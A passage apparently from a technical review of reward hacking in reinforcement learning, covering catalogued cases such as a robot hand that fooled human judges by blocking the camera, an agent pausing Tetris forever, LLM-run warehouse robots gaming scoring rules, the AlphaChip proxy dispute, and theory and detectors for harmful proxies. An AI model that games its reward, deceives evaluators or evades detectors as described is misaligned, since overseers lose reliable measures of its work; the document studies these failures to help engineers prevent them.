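Under the published reward, an agent could probably earn more by stacking the brick than by holding on to it. The trained agents reached returns above 100 in 150 steps, so the rewards must have come at every step. If an agent has gripped the brick after 50 steps, holding it for the remaining 100 earns 25. Stacking it successfully earns 90 over the same period, if lowering and releasing it takes 10 unrewarded steps. But if a half-trained agent loses the brick for good whenever it fails, trying to stack earns more on average only when it succeeds more than 28% of the time.

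The same calculation applies to the flipped brick, which earned at most 0.25 per step from the grasping reward. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". If the values in the table were already in place, though, stacking still earned the most reward, and the faulty height measurement made it easy for the agent to stop at a lower reward. The researchers found these failures while they were still designing the reward, so the values may have been different at the time.

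The video of the failures suggests that the team noticed them by watching the robot. The paper doesn't describe a separate fix for each one. The agents learned the whole task when the researchers added rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. They also learned it with a reward for stacking alone when episodes started at points along a successful attempt, so there was no grasping reward to exploit.

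### Collecting the same reward again

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, many of them from games. In one, researchers wanted an agent to win races in the boat-racing game CoastRunners but used the game's score as its reward, which included points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players.

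The loop depended on the course as well as the reward formula. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. An engineer who reads only the formula could therefore miss a loop that the layout of the plant makes possible.

In another case, designers wanted a team of agents to defeat its enemies quickly in StarCraft II battles, and rewarded it for damaging their health or shields. Some enemies have shields that regrow, so the agents let those enemies recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing them off. After the designers closed this loophole, agents broke the simulator. A cooling controller rewarded for every degree it removed would have a similar incentive to let the building warm up first.

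In an experiment published in 2004, researchers trained a Lego Mindstorms robot to follow a marked path by rewarding it for staying on the path. It could move forward, turn left or turn right, so they expected it to advance. Instead, it combined turns to zigzag slowly backwards, and drove back and forth along the first straight section. The robot's sensors were too limited for a reward based on its position along the path, so the researchers added a reward for selecting the forward action.

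### Standing still to avoid a penalty

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy VII built a program that learned to play Nintendo games by making numbers in the console's memory go up. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it avoided the loss by pausing the game forever, and nothing in its objective required the game to continue.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulated warehouse in which one robot picks items from the shelves and takes them to a transfer zone, and another packs them. Packing an item earns 10 points, and idle robots lose points. Language models control the robots and read the scoring rules, so they may game a reward without being trained on it. In rare cases the packer stayed at its station and lost points because it could not determine whether it would be penalized for doing the picker's job. In others it went to the shelf and took the item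 before the picker could.

The researchers could see why from the models' written explanations, which a network trained with PPO does not produce. Taking over the picker's job may not have been bad for the warehouse, because it shortened the operation. It would be a problem if the roles were separate for a reason the scoring rules left out, such as keeping the packer out of the aisles.

Designers of dispatching systems often try to prevent idleness in advance. The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Order Picking in Warehouse Operations* (2024) loses 1 point if it stays idle when it could be earning a reward. *Vehicle management in a modular production context using Deep Q-Learning* (2022) instead gives no reward for doing nothing. Its agent, which assigns transport jobs to driverless vehicles, earns rewards for four things:

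- each finished part
- each processing step a part goes through
- each decision that sends a vehicle on a job
- each simulated second without a deadlock

These are precautions rather than recorded failures, but they could create new problems. A reward for every job assigned favours sending vehicles on trips, useful or not. A reward for every second without a deadlock favours keeping traffic low, which may reduce production. The researchers write that the reward was one of the hardest parts to configure and that its four components were difficult to balance.

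### Satisfying the measurement

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects using human judgements in place of a written reward formula. People watched pairs of video clips, all filmed from one camera angle, and chose the one that looked closer to success. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. A second camera angle might also have worked.

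A program that generates training conditions can also be rewarded for the wrong behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe one that adjusted the forces on a simulated robot's joints while two agents learned to control the robot. The researchers wanted conditions that were difficult but manageable, so they rewarded the program for the gap between the two agents' scores. It appeared to distinguish between the agents, making the task easier for one and much harder for the other. This widened the gap without producing useful practice, and the training failed. The researchers never fully worked out how the program distinguished between the agents.

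In the closest case from an operating plant, an agent set a chiller to 47 °F because two sensors disagreed. Luo and colleagues show that readings from chiller sensors jumped after recalibration, which gives some support to their view that the agent was correcting for a faulty sensor. But they note that the sensors measure the water at slightly different places and may disagree even when both are accurate.

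Recalibrating a sensor can turn such a correction into an error. If technicians recalibrated the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, 2 °F over the limit. The agent retrained every day, but on all the data collected so far, so readings from before the repair could slow its adjustment.

### Costs outside the formula and errors in the simulator

An agent can also improve its score by shifting a problem to where the reward formula doesn't count it. In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, the agent held cars on a motorway ramp so that traffic on the motorway moved faster. An agent could do something similar in the simulated office whose reward leaves out gas. These cases can be hard to notice because every measured figure may look good.

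Errors in a simulator are usually easier to see. In a 2019 case, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In 2018, a bug in a popular set of training tasks let a robot arm move a table instead of the block on top of it. Both errors are obvious on video, but an impossible cycle time in a table of factory results might go unnoticed.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases matter outside simulation. Just as the designers of the walking robot made a false assumption about the simulator's physics, the designers of a real traffic system might wrongly assume that its software has no bugs. The comparison is strongest for controllers that keep learning on real equipment. A policy trained only in simulation will usually fail on real equipment if it depends on a simulator error, whereas a controller that learns in the plant can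 learn to exploit faults in the plant itself.

### The dispute over chip placement

Chip design is the most contested case, and the only one here whose products reached large-scale use. In 2021 Google researchers published a method, later named AlphaChip, for arranging the large blocks on a chip, such as its memories. The goal is a chip with short wiring, low power use and signals that arrive on time. Fully wiring every trial layout would be too slow for training, so the agent's reward is based on a quicker estimate.

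The agent places the blocks one at a time on a grid. A conventional program then places the smaller components, and the agent receives a single reward, the negative of a *proxy cost*. With the weights used by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the cost is

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wire length is estimated before the wires are in place. Density measures how tightly components are packed, and congestion estimates how crowded the wiring will be. None of these terms measures signal timing directly.

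Cheng and colleagues used a commercial design tool to finish layouts from several methods and measure the results. For a four-core processor called BlackParrot, in an older 45-nanometre technology, they found:

| Layout method | Proxy cost | Final wire length (human = 100) | Total timing shortfall (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 112 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 128 | 1,487 |
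| Commercial placement tool | 1.024 | 89 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 184 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 1.151 | 104 | 868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 100 | 322 |

The timing shortfall is the total amount by which signals arrive late, so smaller is better. The human layout had the worst proxy cost but the smallest timing shortfall. Simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes and becomes stricter about which ones it keeps, had the best proxy cost yet the largest shortfall. Because simulated annealing isn't a learning method, the mismatch between proxy cost and timing on this chip comes from the proxy formula, not from anything specific to reinforcement learning.

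The three terms show where the mismatch arises. The human layout had a better estimated wire length than pre-trained AlphaChip's, which lowered its cost by 0.012, but density and congestion raised its cost by about 0.305. The wire-length estimate correctly favored the human layout but had almost no effect on the total. This looks like misweighting in the sense used earlier, though a missing term for timing may also contribute.

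AlphaChip also had the best proxy cost on a larger 45-nanometre design, MemPool Group, but the human layout again had shorter wires and better timing. Human experts did better on the final measurements in five of six tests on these two designs across different technologies. AlphaChip had a smaller timing shortfall than simulated annealing in six of nine tests, even though annealing had the better proxy cost in six of nine.

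In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Google researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) rejected an earlier version of this assessment. They objected that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the agent, had used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and had stopped training too early. They also objected to the use of 45- and 12-nanometre designs, because Google had developed the method for chips below 7 nanometres.

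Goldie and colleagues also disputed the evidence about the proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues had found that it had correlations of 0.257 with final wire length, 0.200 with the worst timing delay, and 0.048 with both power and total timing shortfall, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They called this a poor match. Goldie and colleagues called it "weak but positive" and replied that machine learning often relies on weakly correlated proxies. They added that the figures came from a single 45-nanometre design and only from layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9.

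Excluding layouts that score poorly can make a correlation look weaker than it is across the full range. However, the correlation among layouts that score well matters a great deal, because the agent chooses among these late in training. A proxy that can separate terrible layouts from decent ones may be little help in finding the best one.

The updated assessment answers many of Google's objections. Cheng and colleagues started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, used 256 collecting programs, doubled the suggested training length and added 7-nanometre designs. They reached a better proxy cost on Google's public test design than Google's published reference, which suggests they trained the agent properly. Pre-training greatly reduced the final wire length on BlackParrot, which supports Google on that point, but human experts and simulated annealing still generally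 did better than the agent.

Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips. In 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks by their final measurements without knowing how each was made. The agent's layouts came first more often than those by human experts or either of two commercial tools. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI processors, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated complaints about it and upheld the work in 2024.

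Outsiders cannot repeat the blind comparison because the designs are confidential and the commercial tools' licences forbid public comparisons. Both sides also have a stake in the result. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the work on AlphaChip, and Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, a competing method.

The two sets of results can both be right. Google's researchers say that the density and congestion terms probably need adjusting for older technologies, which fits the imbalance in the BlackParrot figures. Google's engineers also judged layouts by final measurements, so they could reject a layout that scored well only on the proxy cost before it went into production. The public tests give good evidence that the proxy cost can rank layouts badly, but they do not show that Google's finished chips were worse as a result.

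### What the record leaves out

Excluding chip placement, ten of the twelve cases sorted above happened in simulations or video games, and one involved a small laboratory robot. Only the chiller case comes from an operating plant, and the agent in that case may have done nothing wrong.

There are few recorded cases from operating plants, partly because few plants have used these controllers. For commercial cooling, Rawat counts the two trials by Luo and colleagues as live experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Rawat does not count Google's data-centre cooling, for lack of a public first-hand source confirming that it used reinforcement learning. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, say that their core reinforcement learning algorithm resembles the one used to cool Google's data centres.

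Safeguards also stop some failures before they become incidents. In the cooling trials, the old controller took over automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. The researchers or Trane could also switch the agent off, and a person had to switch it back on. These measures protect the plant, but they prevent anyone from finding out what the agent would have done next.

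Firms may not report the failures they do see because a report could reveal how a plant works, worry customers or create legal trouble. Engineers who find a bad policy in simulation may treat it as an ordinary bug, correct the reward formula and publish only the final version. Luo and colleagues, unusually, described their difficulties at length to help later projects. Academic research supplies only some of the missing cases because, as Roy notes, most of it uses benchmarks with ready-made rewards.

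Publicly reported cases are not a representative sample. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts for being surprising, and they say that researchers mostly share such stories informally. A robot that flips a brick is more memorable than a scheduler that finishes a few orders late. Sixteen of the accounts are newly documented and come from the scientists involved, so they are more reliable than retellings, though not more representative.

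Nobody can use these lists to calculate how often reward hacking happens, because they leave out the agents that behaved as intended. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020, which could have come from hundreds of projects or many thousands. Estimating a rate requires checking every run in a defined group. Shihab (2025) attempted this in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, using automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes in 15 simulated environments. The rate of detected hacking depended strongly on how dense the reward was and how well it matched the true objective. A rate measured in those environments is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a plant with a different reward, and it also depends on what the detectors count as hacking.

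## When optimising a proxy harms the real goal

An engineer cannot tell from lists of past failures whether a new reward formula is safe to train on. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) made that question precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

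### A test that almost every proxy fails

Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode, choosing a slow, medium or fast cycle for a batch.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 10 | 10 |
| Always medium | 6 | 3 |
| Always fast | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only possible policies, the proxy is unhackable. It undervalues the medium cycle, but it ranks the three policies correctly.

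However, learned policies usually choose actions with certain probabilities. An agent that picks the slow cycle half the time and the fast cycle half the time averages 5 under both formulas. Switching to this mixture from "always medium" raises the proxy return from 3 to 5 and lowers the true return from 6 to 5, so the proxy is hackable. Giving the medium cycle a proxy value of 5.9 would not fix this, because a mixture with 59.5% slow cycles averages 5.95 under both formulas. Only a value of exactly 6 prevents this, which makes the proxy the same as the true reward.

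Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that policies and rewards do not depend on earlier history, but it assumes nothing else about how the plant responds to actions.

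Optimising a proxy can lower the true return even when every policy considered is good. In the batch example, a policy with 93% slow and 7% medium cycles has a true return of 9.72 and a proxy return of 9.51, while one with 96% slow and 4% fast cycles has 9.6 for both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but lowers the true one, though only by 0.12.

Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Engineers who let an agent choose among a dozen fixed schedules are in a similar position,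 and could check every pair of schedules for such a reversal.

The theorem does not establish which policies training will reach. In the batch example, the policy with the highest proxy return always picks the slow cycle, which is also best for the true objective, so a fully trained agent would do no harm even though the proxy is hackable. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy would be unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". But their result does mean that engineers cannot expect an imperfect formula to be safe for every policy an agent might learn, so they have to limit the policies, limit the training or check the outcome.

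### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

Earlier in 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents on each of nine proxy rewards and scored them with the reward the team had designated as true. The proxies covered road traffic, a pandemic, the video game Riverraid and insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. To make agents more or less capable, the team varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

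| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
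| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five cases. In four of them it fell sharply at a particular network size, as the agent changed to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

The clearest example is the motorway ramp from the previous section. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, while the agent controls the acceleration of a few others. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

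Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops, the others travel at 30, and the average speed rises to 28.6. The stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but it keeps raising the average commute for as long as it waits. On a 3 km trip, merging gives everyone a commute of 111 seconds. If the car on the ramp waits an hour, the average is about 270 seconds, although the other 20 drivers arrive sooner.

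In other cases, whether optimising the proxy did harm depends more on what counts as the true objective. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent restrictions while hospitals still look quiet. In the insulin task, larger networks used more insulin, which cost more than the hospital visits it prevented, but many patients would prefer that policy because it lowered their health risk.

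Some misspecified rewards did no harm. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks flew better and so also scored more points in the game. A few agents instead used a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.

Longer training on the Riverraid proxy, which put too little weight on smooth movement, eventually lowered the true reward, so the "No" in the table appears to describe network size only. In traffic, giving the agent finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. A plant could therefore run well for years under a faulty reward and then run badly after an upgrade to its valves or sensors. Hacking can also appear suddenly during training, as it did in 24% of detected cases in later data from Shihab. In 67% of cases it appeared gradually.

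A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not rule out harm. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they checked, using policies from early in training and from the point of highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower in the trained agents but still high, and it was negative only when average speed was the proxy for commute time on the motorway. Each measurement compares runs of a single policy, so it cannot show whether the next policy will be better.

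The researchers designed the proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary reward formulas fail.

### Detecting a harmful policy by its actions

Sudden shifts are hard to predict from earlier results, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one that performs reasonably well. It runs the unknown policy and calculates the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the situations that arise. The score is either the average distance over the run or the range from smallest to largest, and a high score suggests that the unknown policy is harmful.

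The researchers tested this on 74 policies, leaving out ambiguous ones. One researcher had labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing the policies' true rewards. The percentages below give the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger both measure the distance between probability distributions.

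| Task and fault | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one area | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed replaces commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

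Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task, and an engineer would not know in advance which detector to use. The samples are also small. The first row has only 21 pairs of problematic and acceptable policies, so the gap between 81.0% and 76.2% comes from a single pair.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of problematic policies it catches. All three detectors score 0.824 in the first row. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, because seven of them are problematic.

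The detectors measure how much an agent differs from the trusted policy, not how much harm it does, so they could also flag an agent that finds a better way to run a plant. If engineers used a detector's score in training, the agent might learn to evade the detector.

### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this happens when an agent optimises a proxy reward.

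Suppose a workshop has 42 machine-hours a week. Product A takes two hours and is worth 3 to the owners, while product B takes one hour and is worth 1. The proxy gives 1 for every piece. An idle workshop that follows the steepest increase in the proxy adds A and B equally until it runs out of hours:

| Plan | A | B | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All hours in use | 14 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
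| Highest proxy | 0 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Best for the owners | 21 | 0 | 21 | 63 |

At first, each extra piece also benefits the owners. Once all the available hours are used, the only way to make more pieces is to replace one A with two Bs, which raises the proxy (the number of pieces) by 1 and lowers the true value by 1.

Policies have the same geometry as the workshop's possible plans. To calculate a policy's return, multiply the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes that action there, discounting later visits, and add up the results. The possible combinations of visit frequencies form a shape with flat sides. Training can move freely inside this shape until it reaches a side. It then has to follow that side, and the true return may fall along it.

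Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between two rewards as an angle. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank every policy the same way. In the workshop, the angle between the prices (3, 1) and (1, 1) is about 27 degrees. If the engineers know that the angle is at most θ, they can stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its full rate, which is 45% for 27 degrees. Once the workshop's hours are full, the proxy rises at 32% of its full rate, so training stops at a true value of 56.

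The rule depends on knowing the angle. If the engineers had assumed an angle of at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 17%, and training would have continued until the true value fell to 42. The rule is also pessimistic, so it can stop training too soon. If A were worth 1 and B worth 3, the angle would be the same, but stopping early would leave the true value at 56 when it could have reached 126.

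Karwowski and colleagues tested their account on small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated processes. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to make proxies that agreed with the true reward to different degrees. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. That figure includes drops of any size, and engineers do not choose rewards at random, so the rate in industrial plants could be much higher or lower.

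Early stopping prevented every drop in the true return but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. Engineers might estimate the angle by having experts score some of the plant's behaviour, but for a plant with hundreds of sensors they would also need a practical way to estimate the visit frequencies. The method suits tasks where a fall in the true return would be much worse than a missed improvement.

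### Staying close to a trusted policy

Many plants already have a controller that works acceptably. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to such a controller, which they call the *base policy*. Under their definition, the proxy correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that occur under the base policy, but an agent trained on the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

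*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. In the batch example, the best policy under the proxy always chooses the slow cycle, and no base policy can have a higher true return. The proxy is therefore not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

On the motorway, average speed is a reasonable proxy as long as cars drive roughly as people do. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation says nothing about what happens when they do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for visiting states and taking actions that are rare under the base policy. They proved that

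true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is an improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The correlation is r, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions.

Suppose the base policy spends 2% of its time in a group of unusual situations, and the new policy differs only in how often it enters them. χ² is about 0.02 if the new policy spends 4% of its time there, and about 11.8 if it spends 50%. With a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the true reward, the formula guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.09 standard deviations in the first case and 2.06 in the second. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, the formula guarantees nothing.

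A simpler penalty compares only the action probabilities at each step, so it can miss errors that build up. In the insulin simulator, giving slightly too little insulin at every dose looks harmless at each step but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalties of this kind cannot generally guarantee an improvement. The detectors described above also compare actions, so they may miss the same errors.

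The experiments reused three of the simulators from the 2022 study. Both penalties use χ². All figures below are true rewards, so higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
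| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all three tasks. Adding the penalty on states and actions prevented this, and the resulting policies achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The insulin task reverses the earlier roles, with the true reward now measuring the patient's health and the proxy putting too much weight on the cost of insulin. Whether a policy counts as reward hacking in this simulator therefore depends on which goal the researchers choose as the true one.

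The results are somewhat optimistic because each uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Engineers without access to the true reward could not choose the strength this way, although the penalty on states and actions worked well over a fairly wide range of strengths. They would also need to estimate the correlation, for example by having operators score a sample of the plant's records.

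The penalty can also block useful discoveries. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which a policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the formula cannot confirm any improvement. In the cooling trials, the old controller kept many of its settings the same. If it had been the base policy, the penalty would have discouraged the agent from trying new settings that might save energy.

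Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the guarantee. They train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same units, their guaranteed gain is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 5, this formula guarantees a true gain of 1.0, compared with 0.82 from the earlier one. The guarantee is higher because changes in behaviour that directly earn proxy reward now add less to the penalty. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments, which is partly to be expected because their method optimises for the worst case. The method still needs a reasonable estimate of the correlation.

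### Whether dense rewards lead to more hacking

Shihab reports that dense rewards reduced hacking by 18.7% compared with sparse ones, although the circling bicycle and the flipped brick, which both involved intermediate rewards, might suggest that dense rewards are riskier.

This finding comes from an experiment with 600 training runs in five custom environments, separate from the 15,247 training episodes for which the study is known. Shihab varied whether the reward was dense or sparse, whether it matched the true objective well or poorly, and whether it was simple or complex, and repeated each combination 15 times. A closer match with the true objective reduced hacking by 31.2%, while complexity raised it by 9.4%.

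The size of these effects is unclear. The study's results list the effect of density as −0.187, which normally means a drop of 18.7 percentage points, but the text describes it as a percentage reduction. A hacking rate of 30% would fall to about 11% under the first reading and about 24% under the second.

Varying one feature of the reward while balancing the others is a good way to test for a causal effect, but the result also depends on how the study identifies hacking. In the larger dataset, three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3%. Each of the other 13,091 episodes counted as hacking if at least three of six automatic detectors flagged it. Shihab acknowledges that this is circular and measures the detectors' accuracy only against the experts' labels. Against those labels, 78.4% of the detectors' flags were correct, and they caught 81.7% of the hacking. Shihab does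 not explain who or what labelled the 600 runs.

The shape of the reward signal may affect how much hacking the detectors report. One detector flags sudden jumps and unusual variation in rewards. A sparse reward jumps when the agent succeeds, so this detector could flag legitimate success as hacking. The detectors adjust to each environment and at least three must agree, which may reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

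There could also be an error in the other direction, because an agent that never finds a sparse reward cannot exploit it and may count as well behaved when it has learned nothing. A fair comparison would include only agents that had learned to earn a substantial proxy return.

The term "dense" also covers both rewards that measure part of the goal exactly and rewards that only hint at progress towards it. Shihab found that dense rewards reduced hacking by a further 7.6% when they matched the true objective well. This is consistent with the idea that frequent rewards help when they measure the goal itself, but Shihab did not compare the two kinds of dense reward. Making a reward sparse does not fix a bad measurement. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object could have fooled its human judges just as easily if they had scored it once, at the end of each attempt.

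## Testing and revising a reward function

Most engineers test a reward by training an agent on it, watching what the agent does and adjusting the formula. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 expert practitioners surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This is slow, and a bad result could come from either the reward or the learning process. Engineers can find many faults sooner by adding up the rewards for a few imagined runs of the plant.

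### How experts write rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward function. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal was to be hungry for as few of an episode's 200 steps as possible. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

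A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have specified the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added hints to the reward, and 53% submitted a reward that did not encode the task. One such reward was −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent earns 0.3 at almost every step there, while on the way to the food it may become thirsty and earn −1 per step.

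Most participants (83%) chose reward values by asking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which can lead an agent to stay in a mildly good state to keep collecting reward.

The layout also affected whether a reward worked. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right policy, but only 14 did in every layout, including those with food and water in opposite corners. A reward therefore needs testing in difficult conditions as well as easy ones, and the difficult ones may not be obvious. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) reports that one flaw in a driving reward showed up on a nearly empty road, where the simulated car crashed, and describes a program that searches for test conditions that reveal flaws.

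Participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward that participants had tried. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. During training with an algorithm called DDQN, one person's early reward kept an agent free of hunger for an average of 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 steps for the reward they submitted, which had values of up to 100.

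In a larger experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors. The reward functions' rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. Some of this difference is expected, because the discount factor helps determine which policy is best. But the rankings of 107 reward functions under PPO and DDQN were also unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. The rankings reflect performance over the whole of training, so a reward function that taught a good policy slowly would rank low. Engineers who change the algorithm or the discount factor should still test the reward function again.

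Published reward functions have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and developed eight checks for reward functions. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate returns, seven gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway through its trip than to one that stayed parked. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

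### Ranking a few hours by hand

Suppose a hot press glues wooden boards. The controller loads a board, closes the press, holds the board under heat and unloads it, which takes ten minutes if done properly. Boards unloaded too soon are scrapped. A jam stops the press for the rest of the hour and may bend its plates. The engineers' first draft of the reward gives 1 each time the press closes on a board and 3 for each good board. It subtracts 2 for each scrapped board and 5 for each jam.

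The engineers describe five possible hours and ask the operators to rank them, best first, before anyone calculates the returns. The table gives the returns without discounting, for the first draft and for two later ones:

| Operators' ranking | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six good boards | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Five good boards | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Eight rushed boards, three of them scrap | 17 | 17 | 14 |
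| Press stays idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three good boards, then a jam | 8 | −7 | −8 |

The first draft puts the hour with a jam above the idle hour, which the operators would never do. The second draft raises the penalty for a jam from 5 to 20, and the returns then follow the operators' ranking. (The third draft fixes a fault that this check misses.)

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*:

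score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

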